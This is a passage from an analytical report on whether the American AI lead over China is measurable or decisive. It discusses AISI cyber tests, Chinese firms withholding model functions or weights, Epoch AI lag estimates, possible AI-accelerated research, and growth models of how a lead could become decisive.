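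AISI's tests suggest a partial answer to the disclosure problem. A model that breaks into a network built for testing demonstrates a general ability without revealing a flaw in any rival's systems. A government could publish such results to make a threat more believable. But the rival might doubt that the model would do as well against an alert security team, and would have time after the announcement to strengthen its defences.

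China's controls may also make future leads harder to measure. Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it, Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba released its newest Qwen model without the weights. If more companies withhold functions or weights, open-weight models could appear to fall further behind while the versions inside Chinese laboratories keep up. If the American government mistook this apparent gap for its real lead, it might be dangerously overconfident.

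### If AI speeds up its own research

Short leads today don't rule out a long one later, because a leader whose AI greatly accelerated its research might pull away. Epoch AI finds that progress on its index has sped up. The change came around the time companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains models through trial and reward. The timing suggests that better methods explain at least part of the acceleration, but it doesn't show that AI systems caused it by improving their successors.

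Lengthening leads would be a more useful sign, but the measurements so far conflict. Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag rose from an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025 to four months in early 2026, while AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber ability fell over a similar period. In Sytsma's simulation, extreme dominance depended most on whether the technology gap widened by itself. These small, conflicting changes don't show whether that is happening.

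A lead might become decisive without getting longer if economic growth sped up. In Forethought's model, a country seven months ahead has an economy only 22 percent larger than its rival's if output doubles every two years, but 128 times as large if output doubles every month. The American lead over China might already be long enough to be decisive, but only if growth became faster than any in economic history.

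The first signs of such a change might also appear inside a company, where public indexes can't measure them. A laboratory could use an unreleased model for research and build its successor before outsiders had tested either one. Rivals would then see an ordinary gap between released models while the laboratory's actual lead grew.
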